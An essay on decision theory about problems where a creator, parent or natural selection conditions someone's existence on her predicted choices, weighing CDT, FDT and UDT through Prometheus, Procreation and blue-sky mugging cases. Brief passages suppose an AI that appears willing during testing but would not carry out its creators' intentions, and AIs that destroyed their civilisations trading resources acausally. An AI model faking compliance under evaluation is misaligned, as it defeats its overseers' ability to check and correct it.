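Even this measures her preference only if we already know which decision theory she follows and which worlds she cares about. One reader of *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a post by the LessWrong user omnizoid, argued that the dispute between CDT and FDT in such cases is a difference in values. On this view, someone who acts on FDT's advice values all her copies equally, while someone who acts on CDT's advice cares only about the copy she finds herself to be. Wei Dai called this a fair point but said it wasn't the only difference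 between the theories. He added that a UDT agent can value some copies more than others, as long as she doesn't change those values in response to what she observes.

Another reader objected that FDT doesn't give an agent any values. If two identical prisoners each want only to go home soon, an FDT prisoner cooperates without caring about her twin, because she recognises that the twin will make the same decision. The first reader replied that the point was about cases where one copy makes itself worse off so that others do better.

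The Prometheus problem is close to those cases. Leaving $100 behind makes the woman poorer in her own world, in exchange for a policy under which more possible worlds contain her. If she takes both boxes, she may be very glad that this world contains her but not care how many others do. The test would then miss a preference she has.

None of this would show that the blueprint wanted anything, since any preference the test detects is one she has now.

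### "But I already exist"

Aris Katsaris, the most persistent critic in the discussion of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, argued that the woman has nothing to gain by taking one box. He reasoned that anyone choosing a strategy exists, so she can't lose her existence by disappointing Prometheus, and that nobody can reward or punish a person who never exists. Since both kinds of chooser exist, and those who take both boxes get $200 instead of $100, he thought the two-boxers were obviously winning.

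Suppose the pile holds 1,000 blueprints of each kind, and Prometheus is right 99% of the time. He creates 990 people who take one box and 10 who take both. Katsaris and his opponents both count correctly, but they compare different things. Katsaris compares the people who face the boxes, and each person who takes both is $100 richer than each person who takes one. His opponents compare the blueprints, and a blueprint for someone who takes one box is 99 times as likely to become a person as a blueprint for someone who takes both.

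Essentially the same dispute arises when an agent can see the million in a transparent box, and Katsaris at first rejected taking one box there too. He later changed his mind about that game because the sort of agent who takes one box finds it full more often, though he wasn't sure he could bring himself to take only one. Anyone who agrees but still wants to take both of Prometheus's boxes needs to find a relevant difference between the two problems.

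One reader suggested that Prometheus did his filtering before the agent was born. Embryos can't think, so she is already past the filter by the time she can consider the problem. Another reader asked in response what would happen if Omega had filled the transparent boxes before the agent was born. Moving the prediction back a few decades doesn't seem like a reason to change the answer, so the timing can't be what matters.

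A better candidate is that nobody ever observes the bad outcome. An agent in the transparent game may find Box B empty, but no woman ever finds that Prometheus didn't create her. One reader thought this made it dangerous to update on one's own existence. Usually, people who could see evidence for a claim could also see evidence against it, and the possible changes in their probabilities balance out on average. Here, the women Prometheus created raise their probability of existing to 1, and nobody lowers hers to 0.

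Somebody replied that the woman is updating on what Omega told her, and that Omega could have told her something else, such as that Prometheus favours people who take both boxes. That is true, but she would already have to exist to be told either story.

The LessWrong user wedrifid compared taking both boxes to "quantum suicide". On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. A gambler might arrange to die instantly in every branch where he loses, and claim he is certain to find himself rich. His mistake is to ignore the branches in which he is dead. The woman who says she exists whatever she does also seems to ignore the worlds in which she doesn't exist.

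Katsaris thought the comparison supported him instead. The gambler has to regard the people in the other branches as himself, but Katsaris did not regard the people who would take one box as himself, so he had no reason to help them exist. It also helps his case that the gambler is alive before the measurement and has a future to lose in every branch, whereas a world in which Prometheus leaves the blueprint in the pile contains nobody who had anything to lose. The woman can still care about such worlds, but she can ignore them without being reckless with her own life.

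In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra*, omnizoid distinguishes the best kind of agent to be from the rational thing to do, as Schwarz does. A reader of the post quoted an example from Parfit that illustrates the distinction. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and so immune to threats. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does under its influence is not.

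The man can take the drug because he exists before he needs it. Similarly, omnizoid points out that Parfit's hitchhiker has something to do before he reaches the city, so there is a time when he can try to be rational about the deal. The woman has no such time, because Prometheus found the policy already in her blueprint.

So the objection shows that she can't gain anything by taking one box once she faces the boxes. A supporter of UDT can agree and still judge the policy by the chances she had before Prometheus chose.

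### When the creator demands something terrible

Because leaving $100 behind is a small sacrifice, Katsaris changed the options to horrible self-mutilation or a million dollars, with Prometheus creating only the people he expected to choose mutilation. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time and the pile holds equal numbers of people who would mutilate themselves and people who would take the money, about 10,000 of the people he creates will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. Katsaris said he would take the money, and that he cared about what someone like him would do, not what most of Prometheus's creations would do.

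An updateless agent doesn't have to choose mutilation. Let M be what the mutilation costs her, in dollars. That policy is worth p × (V − M), and the policy of taking the money is worth (1 − p) × (V + 1,000,000). Mutilation is the better policy when

(2p − 1)V > pM + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

At p = 0.9999, the last term is only $100, because a woman who would take the million almost never gets to collect it. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether V is greater than M. Suppose she values existing at $5 million. If she considers the mutilation as bad as losing $6 million, a life with it would be worse for her than never existing, and she should take the money. Only somebody who considered never existing infinitely bad would have to accept every demand, however harmful.

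If the mutilation would cost her $3 million, she should go through with it, since that policy is worth about $2 million and taking the money is worth about $600. If Prometheus were right only 70% of the time, she should take the money, because doing so would be worth $1.8 million and mutilation $1.4 million.

Critics of FDT can therefore choose a harm just small enough that existing with it is still better than never existing. In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3*, Heighn makes precise a case that omnizoid had proposed. A creator can predict almost perfectly whether people will cut off their legs once they exist, and creates only those who will. Each of them would most like to exist with legs, but would rather exist without legs than never exist. Cutting off their legs doesn't benefit anyone else.

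Heighn accepts that an FDT agent would cut off her legs. omnizoid thinks this shows that FDT is crazy as a theory of rational action, even if it is a good guide to which agents do well. The agent already exists, whatever she does, so she would lose her legs for nothing.

Heighn's *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5* replies that if the creator predicted the agent's choice by running her decision procedure, the procedure also made the decision before she existed. At that point, deciding to keep her legs would have led the creator not to make her. For Heighn, asking what to do is the same as asking what kind of agent to be, because an agent can only do something by having a procedure that does it.

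This reply explains why the woman's choice matches the creator's prediction, but it doesn't follow that, once she is holding the knife, she should act on behalf of the procedure. She can agree that the same procedure ran in the creator's head and gave the answer that led to her creation, and still ask why she should give that answer again now that she exists. Heighn has to say that she can't separate the two answers, since if she would keep her legs, so would the version in the creator's head. That is true of her policy, but omnizoid denies that she should be choosing a policy.

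To show that rational people sometimes do worse, omnizoid imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. A reader replied that the early work on timeless decision theory had already dealt with such cases. The demon rewards people for the decision theory they follow, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what they choose. The creator in the leg case also responds to choices, and would create a CDT agent who wanted to lose her legs for her own reasons. The demon is therefore a poor analogy, but omnizoid doesn't need it. He can say that the creator rewards people in advance for an act that will be irrational when the time comes.

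Another of omnizoid's readers thought that the disagreement depends on whether the woman could be wrong that she exists in the real world. If she may be the creator's simulation, even a CDT agent has a reason to comply, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem. In Prometheus's original game, if his simulations are accurate and she thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box costs her $100 in the real case and brings about a full life in the simulated case. She should take one box if she values that life at more than $100. Katsaris acknowledged the strength of this reading, but said that he wouldn't mind Prometheus switching off his simulation.

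But the simulation reading changes the question, because the simulated woman already exists and can cause what she wants. It also gives the critics a reply. One reader suggested, without fully believing it, that if a creator must always simulate people to predict them, the woman will have existed whatever she decides, so she may as well keep her legs. But she would still risk losing a longer existence outside the simulation, which she may value greatly.

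All these calculations assume that the creator's rule is fixed. The reader who had first tried to apply UDT to the problem thought that refusing might still be better for everyone, because it would deter creators from making horrible demands. Suppose that a creator wants to make people of some kind, and finds that nobody in his pile would mutilate herself. If he would then drop the condition, the women should all refuse. UDT would also recommend refusing, since it would no longer reduce their chances of existing. If he would rather burn the whole pile, refusing means that none of them will exist, and they are back to weighing V against M.

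## Parents and evolution as creators

Prometheus is hypothetical, but everybody has parents and ancestors shaped by natural selection. If parents or natural selection resemble Prometheus closely enough, people who follow FDT or UDT may have to make real sacrifices for an existence they already have.

### A father who faced the same choice

Schwarz used a case called Procreation as an objection to FDT. A woman is deciding whether to have children, and she is certain that having them would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father once faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She places a high value on existing, even miserably.

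If she follows CDT, the decision is easy. Nothing she does can change what her father did, so she stays childless and has a good life. If she follows FDT, she reasons like this:

1. She should compare what would have happened if FDT recommended having children in this situation with what would have happened if it recommended having none.
2. Her father was in this situation and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably have had none.
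3. In that case, she would probably never have existed.
4. She prefers a miserable life to never existing.
5. So she should have children.

Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this case have much worse lives than CDT agents.

Whether FDT recommends having children depends on how the woman values each life and how much the policy affects her chance of existing. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000. The woman has a 0.99 chance of existing if FDT recommends having children and a 0.01 chance if it doesn't. If never existing counts as 0, having children has an expected value of $99,000 and having none has an expected value of $10,000. But if she had an even chance of existing when FDT recommends having none, that option would have an expected value of $500,000, and an FDT agent would stay childless. With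 Heighn's values for the two lives, FDT recommends having children only if that policy makes her more than ten times as likely to exist.

Her father's decision also has to depend on the same reasoning as hers. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink. If the father worked through the five steps himself, he and his daughter are like two calculators doing the same sum. But he may have had a child because his wife wanted one, or because he applied FDT wrongly, as a reader of Heighn's *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* suggested. In either case, their resemblance is more like the calculators' matching colours.

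Some of Schwarz's readers thought the case was impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, his own existence must have depended on what his father did, and so on back through the generations. The first person in the line had no such father and therefore no reason to accept a miserable life, so the family should have ended there. Schwarz answered that the woman needs only a reason to believe that her father faced the same choice.

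This answer works as long as nobody in the family knows their place in the line. If the first man knows that he is first, his problem differs from his daughter's, and under FDT he may stay childless. If he has a daughter by mistake and she knows all this, she has no reason to have a child either, and neither does anyone after her. But if everyone, including the first man, thinks it likely that their parent followed FDT in the same situation, they all face the same problem, which has the same answer under FDT.

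The reader who suspected a mistake also pointed out that the woman would condemn her descendants to similar misery. They might prefer a miserable life to never existing, but they would have that preference only if she had children, so it is a poor reason for having children.

### Whether the case is unfair

Heighn mainly objects that Procreation is unfair. Because the father always follows FDT, FDT agents must choose between misery and probably never existing, while CDT agents can have a good life. In Heighn's view, this punishes people for following FDT rather than for anything they decide. To show how easy such cases are to invent, Heighn has the father follow CDT instead and says that FDT agents then live happily while CDT agents don't exist.

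Heighn also proposes a fairer version, Procreation*, in which the father follows the same theory as his daughter. FDT agents then have children and live miserably, while CDT agents almost certainly never exist.

With Heighn's numbers, the expected values before the father decides are:

| | Father follows FDT | Father follows CDT | Father follows his daughter's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter follows CDT | $990,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
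| Daughter follows FDT | $99,000 | $10,000 | $99,000 |

The middle column doesn't support Heighn. A father who follows CDT will probably have no children, whatever theory his daughter would have followed, so an FDT daughter is as unlikely to exist as a CDT daughter. Heighn takes it for granted that the FDT daughter exists, but not that the CDT daughter does.

In the first column, both daughters have the same father and the same chance of existing. If a CDT daughter had children anyway, she would do just as badly as the FDT daughter. So the FDT daughter does worse because of what she decides, not just because she follows FDT.

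In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replied that FDT agents could do better by following CDT. Heighn objected that following CDT wasn't an option, since the choice was only whether to have children. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answered that people who take CDT's advice "objectively do better". The woman can do better without changing theories by staying childless, which is one of her two options.

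Heighn would say that this option is worse for an FDT agent, because if she stayed childless, her father would probably have stayed childless too. On this view, CDT and FDT agents face different problems, with different probabilities. But the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent uses a single probability that the box is full and an FDT agent uses two, one for each choice. If this difference made it unfair to compare the theories, supporters of FDT couldn't use Newcomb's problem against CDT.

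In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz invents a reversed version of Newcomb's Problem called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game, but people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, while people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. A reader replied that such demons are rare, whereas people often reward those they judge trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation, so FDT may not be needed to explain ordinary cooperation.

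Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. This excludes Newcomb's Revenge, where the outcome depends on behaviour in a different problem. But as Schwarz points out, it isn't clear what "depends" means here. A CDT agent can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which she can't control.

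Sjölander (2026) offers a more precise test in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Sjölander includes an agent's decision theory in a causal model, along with her act and her utility. This lets us ask how well people would do on average if somebody set everyone's theory to CDT, perhaps through education. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as any other theory that leads everyone to the same act, provided that the agents' beliefs are correct and their theory affects their utility only through what they do. The second condition would fail if CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy. It would also fail in one of omnizoid's examples, where roving bands beat up anyone who follows FDT.

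The condition also fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect someone's theory, for instance from her eye movements or neural activity. Her theory then affects both what is in the box and what she takes. With the usual prizes, theories that recommend taking one box do better than CDT only if switching people to CDT raises the chance that the predictor predicts two-boxing by more than 0.1 percentage points.

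Applying this test to Procreation reverses Heighn's complaint. In Procreation, the father's decision depends on his own theory, so changing the daughter's theory changes only what she does. In Procreation*, they share a theory, so changing it also changes whether she exists. If a case is unfair when people's theories affect how they fare other than through their acts, then Procreation is fair and Procreation* is unfair.

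Procreation* can still be useful. Using Heighn's numbers, someone who could choose one theory for the whole family before the father decided should choose FDT. But a teacher who can influence only the daughter should teach her CDT.

A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* similarly argued that, because the daughter in Procreation* already exists, FDT does better only if she cares how many branches of reality contain her. Heighn replied that if she exists and always decides as her father did, she will have children too, so she has little to decide. But Schwarz's case allows the two to decide differently, so she can exist and stay childless. If she has only a conditional preference, she should stay childless in every version, even if she follows FDT.

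### Natural selection as a creator

In the second part of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB argues that natural selection is a creator like Prometheus. The argument starts from how people explain the features of things. They say that a knife has a handle so that you can hold it without cutting yourself, although the handle's later usefulness didn't cause it to be there. They mean that a designer, or some other process, favoured knives that people could hold.

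HonoreDB suggests that one-boxers should take explanations of this kind more literally. They are already willing to say that the box contains a million dollars because they won't take the other one. By the same reasoning, a person exists because she is going to have many children. Natural selection favours genes that lead people to reproduce, so someone who wouldn't reproduce was less likely to exist. A one-boxer who values her existence should therefore have more children than she would otherwise want, and should sometimes be willing to cheat or even murder if that would help her reproduce. HonoreDB recommends that she weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else she cares about, but also asks readers to refute the argument.

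Several of them replied that her ancestors have already reproduced, so staying childless can't make her any less likely to have existed. As in Prometheus's game, this reply is enough for a CDT agent, and for an EDT agent who updates on her own existence. But anyone who takes only one box when both boxes are transparent has already rejected this kind of reply.

Another objection was that natural selection produces descendants of whoever reproduced, without modeling those descendants or forecasting what they will do. HonoreDB wasn't convinced that this matters, and imagined replacing the predictor in Newcomb's problem with someone who finds the past player most similar to you and fills the box if that player took one box. A reader calculated that if you have a 95% chance of choosing as that player did, taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000, the same as with a predictor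 who is right 95% of the time.

The reader then replaced the similar player with the player's parents. You know what your parents did because you exist, so the box is full whatever you choose, and you can take both. HonoreDB answered that the same logic would lead to taking both transparent boxes. For people who take one box there, the question is whether natural selection depends on their reasoning as a good predictor does.

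### The smoking lesion

One reader thought it didn't, because the evolution argument has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes smoking a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and 20% of smokers get cancer but only 2% of non-smokers do. The simplest form of EDT scores smoking at 1 − 20 = −19 and not smoking at −2, so it recommends not smoking. But smoking makes people better off by 1 whether or not they have the lesion, and Neal knows of nobody who disputes that they should smoke.

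In the reader's comparison, smoking corresponds to acting virtuously against one's evolved drives, and the lesion to genes that predispose people to act this way and so made them less likely to be born. A woman's choice may be evidence about which genes she has, but it doesn't change them. Anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem can therefore ignore the evolution argument.

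Another reader disagreed and thought reproduction was more like Newcomb's problem than the smoking lesion, because people pass on their genes only if they actually decide to reproduce. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction concerns the final decision, whatever urges came before it. The lesion, however, gives people an urge to smoke, and once a woman notices the urge, she already has the bad news about her health and learns nothing more from her decision. (Supporters of EDT use this point, known as the "tickle defense", to explain why they would smoke too.)

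Neal discusses a version of the smoking lesion that helps to test this reply. In it, everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Since everybody has the urge to smoke, the only sign that someone has the lesion is the decision itself.

Some philosophers have thought this version impossible. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argued that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, in which case CDT and EDT give the same advice. Neal answers that everybody might know about the correlation. Ellery Eells argued that a lesion couldn't affect which rule rational people use. Neal replies that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that people who are trying to be rational easily make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them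 for a long time.

In this version, EDT seems to recommend giving up smoking even after careful reflection, but Neal would still smoke. If you noticed that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, you wouldn't try to avoid cancer by making a bad decision.

In another of Neal's tests, an agent can pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion. A CDT agent won't pay, because she will smoke whatever the result. An EDT agent apparently should pay and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal considers clearly irrational. Ahmed has defended similar behaviour in Newcomb's problem, arguing that the agent faces a different problem once she has the information, because her choice is no longer a sign of anything.

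If Neal is right, the second reader's reply fails as it stands, because a correlation can involve someone's final decision, and not just her urges, without giving her any reason to decide differently. Even Ahmed's defence of EDT doesn't help the evolution argument, because everyone who considers that argument already knows that she exists, which is like having been given the test result for free.

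But the lesion causes cancer directly, whatever anyone decides, while a gene that inclines people towards a particular decision rule prevents births only by leading its carriers to decide against having children. This difference matters for FDT, and one defender of the evolution argument used it. If a woman's ancestors had the same gene and used the same rule, then supposing that the rule recommends having no children means supposing that they had none. The argument then becomes Schwarz's Procreation, with a long line of ancestors in place of the father.

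An FDT agent therefore has to ask how many of her ancestors decided whether to have children by reasoning as she does. Probably almost none did. As several readers pointed out, they had never heard of such reasoning, so natural selection can't have favoured people who acted on it. One reader imagined a planet where conditions stay the same for a huge number of generations and nobody can leave messages for the future. The argument might work there, but people on Earth grow up in conditions very different from those of their ancestors.

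Another reader suggested that the argument might one day work even on Earth. If enough generations had children because they mistakenly accepted it, their descendants might have a good reason to accept it.

For now, the argument supports only a tiny sacrifice. Suppose a policy of staying childless would have lowered a woman's chance of existing by one in a million, and she values existing at $5 million. If she is an updateless agent, she should give up about $5 to avoid that policy. Having children she doesn't want would be far worse for her than losing $5, and so would committing a murder, if she cares at all about the victim.

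It isn't clear what conforming to natural selection would involve. One reader argued that genes influence how much people want sex and status, but that natural selection has had little time to adapt those desires to contraception. Someone who follows those desires and uses contraception may behave much as her ancestors' genes inclined them to, but have no children.

### Parents who expected something of their child

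Parents, unlike natural selection, can form expectations about their children. HonoreDB thought there must be plenty of people whose parents were justifiably confident about how their child would turn out and wouldn't have had the child otherwise. In a few cases, those expectations would be repugnant.

Suppose a couple has a son only because they are confident that he will take over the farm. He would rather be a teacher. If he knows why they had him, does he have a reason to stay?

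Before the farmer's son is conceived, his parents know nothing about him in particular. They expect him to stay because most farmers' sons in the valley do, and they would expect the same of any other son. Prometheus, by contrast, judges each blueprint separately.

They are closer to the predictor in what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. That predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, filling the opaque box if most people would take one box and leaving it empty if most would take both. Either everybody finds the million or nobody does, and in both cases those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Likewise, if the couple has two sons, the one who becomes a teacher exists just as surely as the one who farms.

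An FDT agent might still see a connection. If the young men of the valley all reason about their parents' hopes in the same way, then the son's reasoning is also that of the older men from whom his parents learned what to expect. Let p be the probability that his parents would have predicted him correctly, and V the value to him of existing as a teacher rather than never existing. Staying on the farm costs him c. He should stay if

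p(V − c) > (1 − p)V

or, rearranged, if c is less than V × (2p − 1) ÷ p. If V is $1 million and his parents are right 90% of the time, he should give up as much as about $889,000 to stay. At 60% he should give up about $333,000, and at 50% nothing. If his parents would have expected the same of him whatever he was going to do, the formula doesn't apply, and he has no reason of this kind to stay.

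Parents may also be right because they raise their son to love farming. In that case they influence his choice through ordinary causation, and he may stay without thinking about why they had him.

The same calculation applies when parents expect something repugnant. A feuding family might have a son because they expect him to kill a neighbour. If he cares about the neighbour, he has to include the neighbour's death in c. Even if his parents predict his choices very accurately, he should refuse to kill unless existing matters more to him than the neighbour's life and the killing's other bad effects combined.

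HonoreDB remarked that the argument also suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for making an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. Suppose the creators would build the AI only if they expected it to carry out their intentions. If it follows an updateless theory and strongly prefers to have existed, it has a reason to carry them out. Its creators are more like Prometheus than parents are, since they can examine a particular program, and perhaps run it, before deciding whether to use it. They may also be able to choose how strongly it prefers to have existed.

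An AI that follows CDT would have no such reason. An updateless AI would comply only if its creators could have predicted a refusal. If they can't distinguish an AI that will carry out their intentions from one that only appears willing during testing, p is one half and the AI has no reason to give up anything. If they can distinguish them reliably, they can discard the programs they expect to disobey.

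## Agreements made or imagined before existence

Engineers who build an AI only if they expect it to carry out their intentions set terms that the AI had no part in choosing. Those terms might seem more binding if the AI would have agreed to them before it existed, as part of a bargain good for everyone who might have existed. Does an agent have to keep a bargain it would have accepted but never had the chance to make?

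Suppose Prometheus tosses a fair coin to choose between two blueprints, one for a woman who cares only about music and one for a woman who cares only about gardens. Whoever he creates will have 100 coins to spend. Spending has diminishing returns. Spending x coins produces √x units of music or gardens, so 100 coins produce 10 units and 64 coins produce 8. Each woman's utility function counts her cause in every world, including worlds where she is never created.

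If whoever exists spends everything on her own cause, the expected amount of music is ½ × 10 = 5. If she gives 36 coins to the other woman's cause, the expected amount is ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. The same is true of gardens, so an agreement to share has higher expected utility on both utility functions. But nobody made such an agreement, and the coin toss has already settled that the music lover exists. She gets 10 units of music if she spends all her coins on music, and 8 if she shares.

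### Insurance that comes too late

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2017 that someone in her position has no reason to share. Armstrong accepts that agents should usually adopt updateless policies, but only because they profit from doing so:

1. An agent who expects to deal with predictors does better if she changes herself in advance into someone who follows updateless policies.
2. This gives her a motive to change only while she still stands to gain from it.
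3. She can't change herself before she exists.
4. From the first moment of her existence, she knows that she isn't the one who missed out, so insurance against never existing can only cost her something.
5. So she never has a motive to buy it.

A homeowner buys fire insurance because her house might burn down. The music lover is more like a homeowner who knows her house has already survived the only fire it will ever face, and so no longer has that reason to buy insurance.

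The first step relies on a familiar criticism of CDT. A CDT agent will turn herself into a one-boxer only for predictors who haven't examined her yet, whereas an agent who also takes non-causal correlations into account would do so for all predictors.

Armstrong thinks even that agent has no profit motive to pay in the counterfactual mugging if she first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails. Suppose the game depended instead on whether 17 × 19 is 323. She could promise to pay in the moment before she works out the answer, but she would do better to finish the multiplication first.

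Most agents can avoid this problem by changing themselves beforehand. Someone who might never have existed can't, because she had no earlier opportunity to do so. Armstrong adds that an agent who refuses this kind of insurance will never find a reason to change her mind. A CDT agent, by contrast, would profit from changing herself before a Newcomb problem.

Armstrong allows three exceptions. In one, the music lover is unsure whether she is real or a simulation that Prometheus is running before the toss. On the figures above, agreeing to share raises her expected music by 2 units if she is the simulation and lowers it by 2 if she is real, so she should agree if she thinks she is more likely to be the simulation. In another, Prometheus simulates both women and lets them negotiate, and both gain by agreeing to share.

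She might also live among agents who have committed to the bargain and punish anyone who breaks it. If the punishment would be worse for her than losing 2 units of music, she should share.

Finally, another world where the coin landed the other way may exist, and she may care about the music there. If the garden lover in that world follows the same policy, sharing produces 8 + 6 = 14 units of music across the two worlds, compared with 10 if they both refuse. This is acausal trade, in which agents who can't affect each other cooperate by predicting each other's policies. Armstrong sees no difference in principle between trading with another world and trading with a distant part of this one.

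Some LessWrong users have discussed a trade of this kind between civilisations. A civilisation that survived the development of AI would set aside a millionth of its resources for similar civilisations that their own AIs had destroyed. It would pay those AIs to give some of their resources to the people they had defeated. If only one civilisation in a thousand survived, and distance and other costs reduced the payments by another factor of a thousand, the defeated civilisations could still expect about a trillionth of their universe. A critic replied that similar civilisations will tend to fail together, and that the AIs may get better offers from others.

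Another participant thought it was normal to trade even with partners who turn out not to exist, as long as they had some chance of existing. An agent willing to do this has more offers to choose from, but she will sometimes give something up and get nothing back. Armstrong would answer that the music lover already knows she will get nothing back.

### Whether being unable to agree is an excuse

The most questionable part of Armstrong's argument is the second step, which makes the case for a policy depend on whether anyone could profit from adopting it. Meacham (2010) examines a similar idea in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had described agents whom standard decision theory leads into disastrous sequences of choices. They defended the theory by arguing that a rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves in advance.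 Meacham argues that this defence has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. If he is right, the music lover can't justify keeping her coins just by pointing out that she had no chance to bind herself.

An agent that already exists can also modify itself too late. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a problem called retro-blackmail to argue that letting a CDT agent modify itself doesn't fix CDT. Once a blackmailer has studied the agent's original program, changing the program can't cause the blackmailer to have studied a different one.

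One could try to get round this by judging the policy from an even earlier time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a Newcomb predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's genes. Committing after her birth to taking one box has no causal effect on the prediction. But if we imagine that she could choose her genes before birth, CDT favours genes for taking one box. The value CDT gives a policy therefore depends on the time from which we judge it.

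If we judge the music lover's policy from before the toss in the same way, sharing comes out ahead by 7 to 5. Armstrong doesn't dispute this calculation but denies that it gives the music lover a reason to share, since nobody was there before the toss to choose for her own benefit.

### The blue-sky mugging

Fallenstein once held a view close to Armstrong's but later gave it up, and used the same example first to support the view and then to oppose it. In the example, Omega asks for payment because of a coin it tossed a million years ago. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have turned the sky green, different people would have grown up, and nobody alive today would have existed. To make the stakes definite, suppose that Omega wants $100 from a woman under the blue sky. Under a green sky, it would have given $10,000 to a village she would have cared about, provided it predicted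 that she would pay.

In 2010, Fallenstein thought she should refuse. In the ordinary counterfactual mugging, an agent who hears about the game before the toss has a reason to become someone who pays. But everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been in a position to gain from paying or had an incentive to become someone who pays.

Fallenstein first made the argument with a story about an AI. A million years ago, Omega calculated a distant digit of pi. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the AI would press a certain button and chose what to do next based on that prediction. If the digit was odd, Omega connected the button to a doomsday device.

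| | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would press | Earth survives and the star Alpha Centauri turns purple | Pressing destroys the solar system now |
| The AI wouldn't press | Omega destroyed Earth a million years ago | Earth survives |

To someone who doesn't know the digit, both policies give Earth an even chance of surviving, but pressing gives it an extra million years if it doesn't survive. The AI's designer knows the digit must be odd, because she exists and Alpha Centauri isn't purple. Fallenstein concluded that she shouldn't build an AI that presses, because it would wipe out humanity for the sake of a world she knows is impossible.

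Fallenstein still thought that an agent should keep to policies she had reason to adopt during her own life. Suppose that Omega charges $1 to enter the counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, it is worth paying the $1 and planning to hand over $100 on tails. An agent who pays the $1 and then refuses on tails has wasted it, because Omega will have predicted her refusal and would have paid nothing on heads. The designer has no such earlier plan and would have to follow one suited to what an imaginary predecessor knew a million years ago.

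By 2014, Fallenstein had changed position, partly because of l-zombies, possible minds that nobody ever runs. If Omega's coin had turned the sky green, the woman who grew up under a blue sky would have been an l-zombie. Omega could still have predicted, without simulating her, whether she would pay, and acted on the prediction. Whether the village got its $10,000 would then have depended on her predicted choice, even though she would never have existed.

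That woman would also have reasoned "I have experiences, so I exist, so the coin must have turned the sky blue". She can't follow this reasoning only in the worlds where its conclusion is true, because Omega predicts that same reasoning. If it leads her to refuse, the village loses the money under a green sky. Fallenstein therefore decided that she should pay. *SUDT* argues that the case for paying in such problems doesn't depend on there being any l-zombies.

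Armstrong and Fallenstein can agree on all the facts, including that under a green sky Omega acts on a prediction about a woman who doesn't exist, and the village gains or loses as a result. They disagree about whether this can give her a reason to pay when she does exist. Fallenstein thinks it is enough that her policy affects what happens in some possible world, but Armstrong thinks someone must be able to profit by adopting the policy, and nobody can if the prediction is made without simulating her. Armstrong used to think it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates an agent or forecasts her choice another way, but came to think this was a mistake.

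The blue-sky mugging may be a poor test of this disagreement, because a person could have a motive during her own life to become a payer. A girl who has always seen a blue sky but has never heard of Omega doesn't know whether Omega collects money under a blue sky or hands it out. If she thinks the two equally likely, and expects people under a green sky to reason as she does, resolving to pay is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 to her. She can resolve to do so at any time before Omega explains the rules, so Armstrong's third step is no obstacle.

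The girl can gain because the prize is money, which she doesn't have yet. If the prize were existence, she would gain nothing by learning that she was on the winning side, since she already exists. So this motive for paying doesn't extend to insurance against never existing, and Armstrong and Fallenstein still disagree about such insurance.

### Creating Bob the Jerk

It is odd to speak of a bargain when only one side can choose. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB calls having children a mutually beneficial trade with natural selection, and considers the objection that nobody can trade with something that has no mind. HonoreDB responds by asking whether a one-boxer would change her mind if a physical law, rather than Omega, determined what went into the boxes. This is a fair reply about the calculation, which needs only a reliable connection between her choice and the result, but it doesn't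 show that she has made an agreement with anybody.

The "Creating Bob the Jerk" problem, which LessWrong users discussed in 2012, comes closer to an agreement because it has two agents. Omega gives a woman a machine that can create Bob, a jerk who would make her life worse. In any world where Bob exists and she doesn't, he will create her if and only if he predicts that she would create him with their positions reversed. She exists and Bob doesn't, and she has to decide whether to use the machine.

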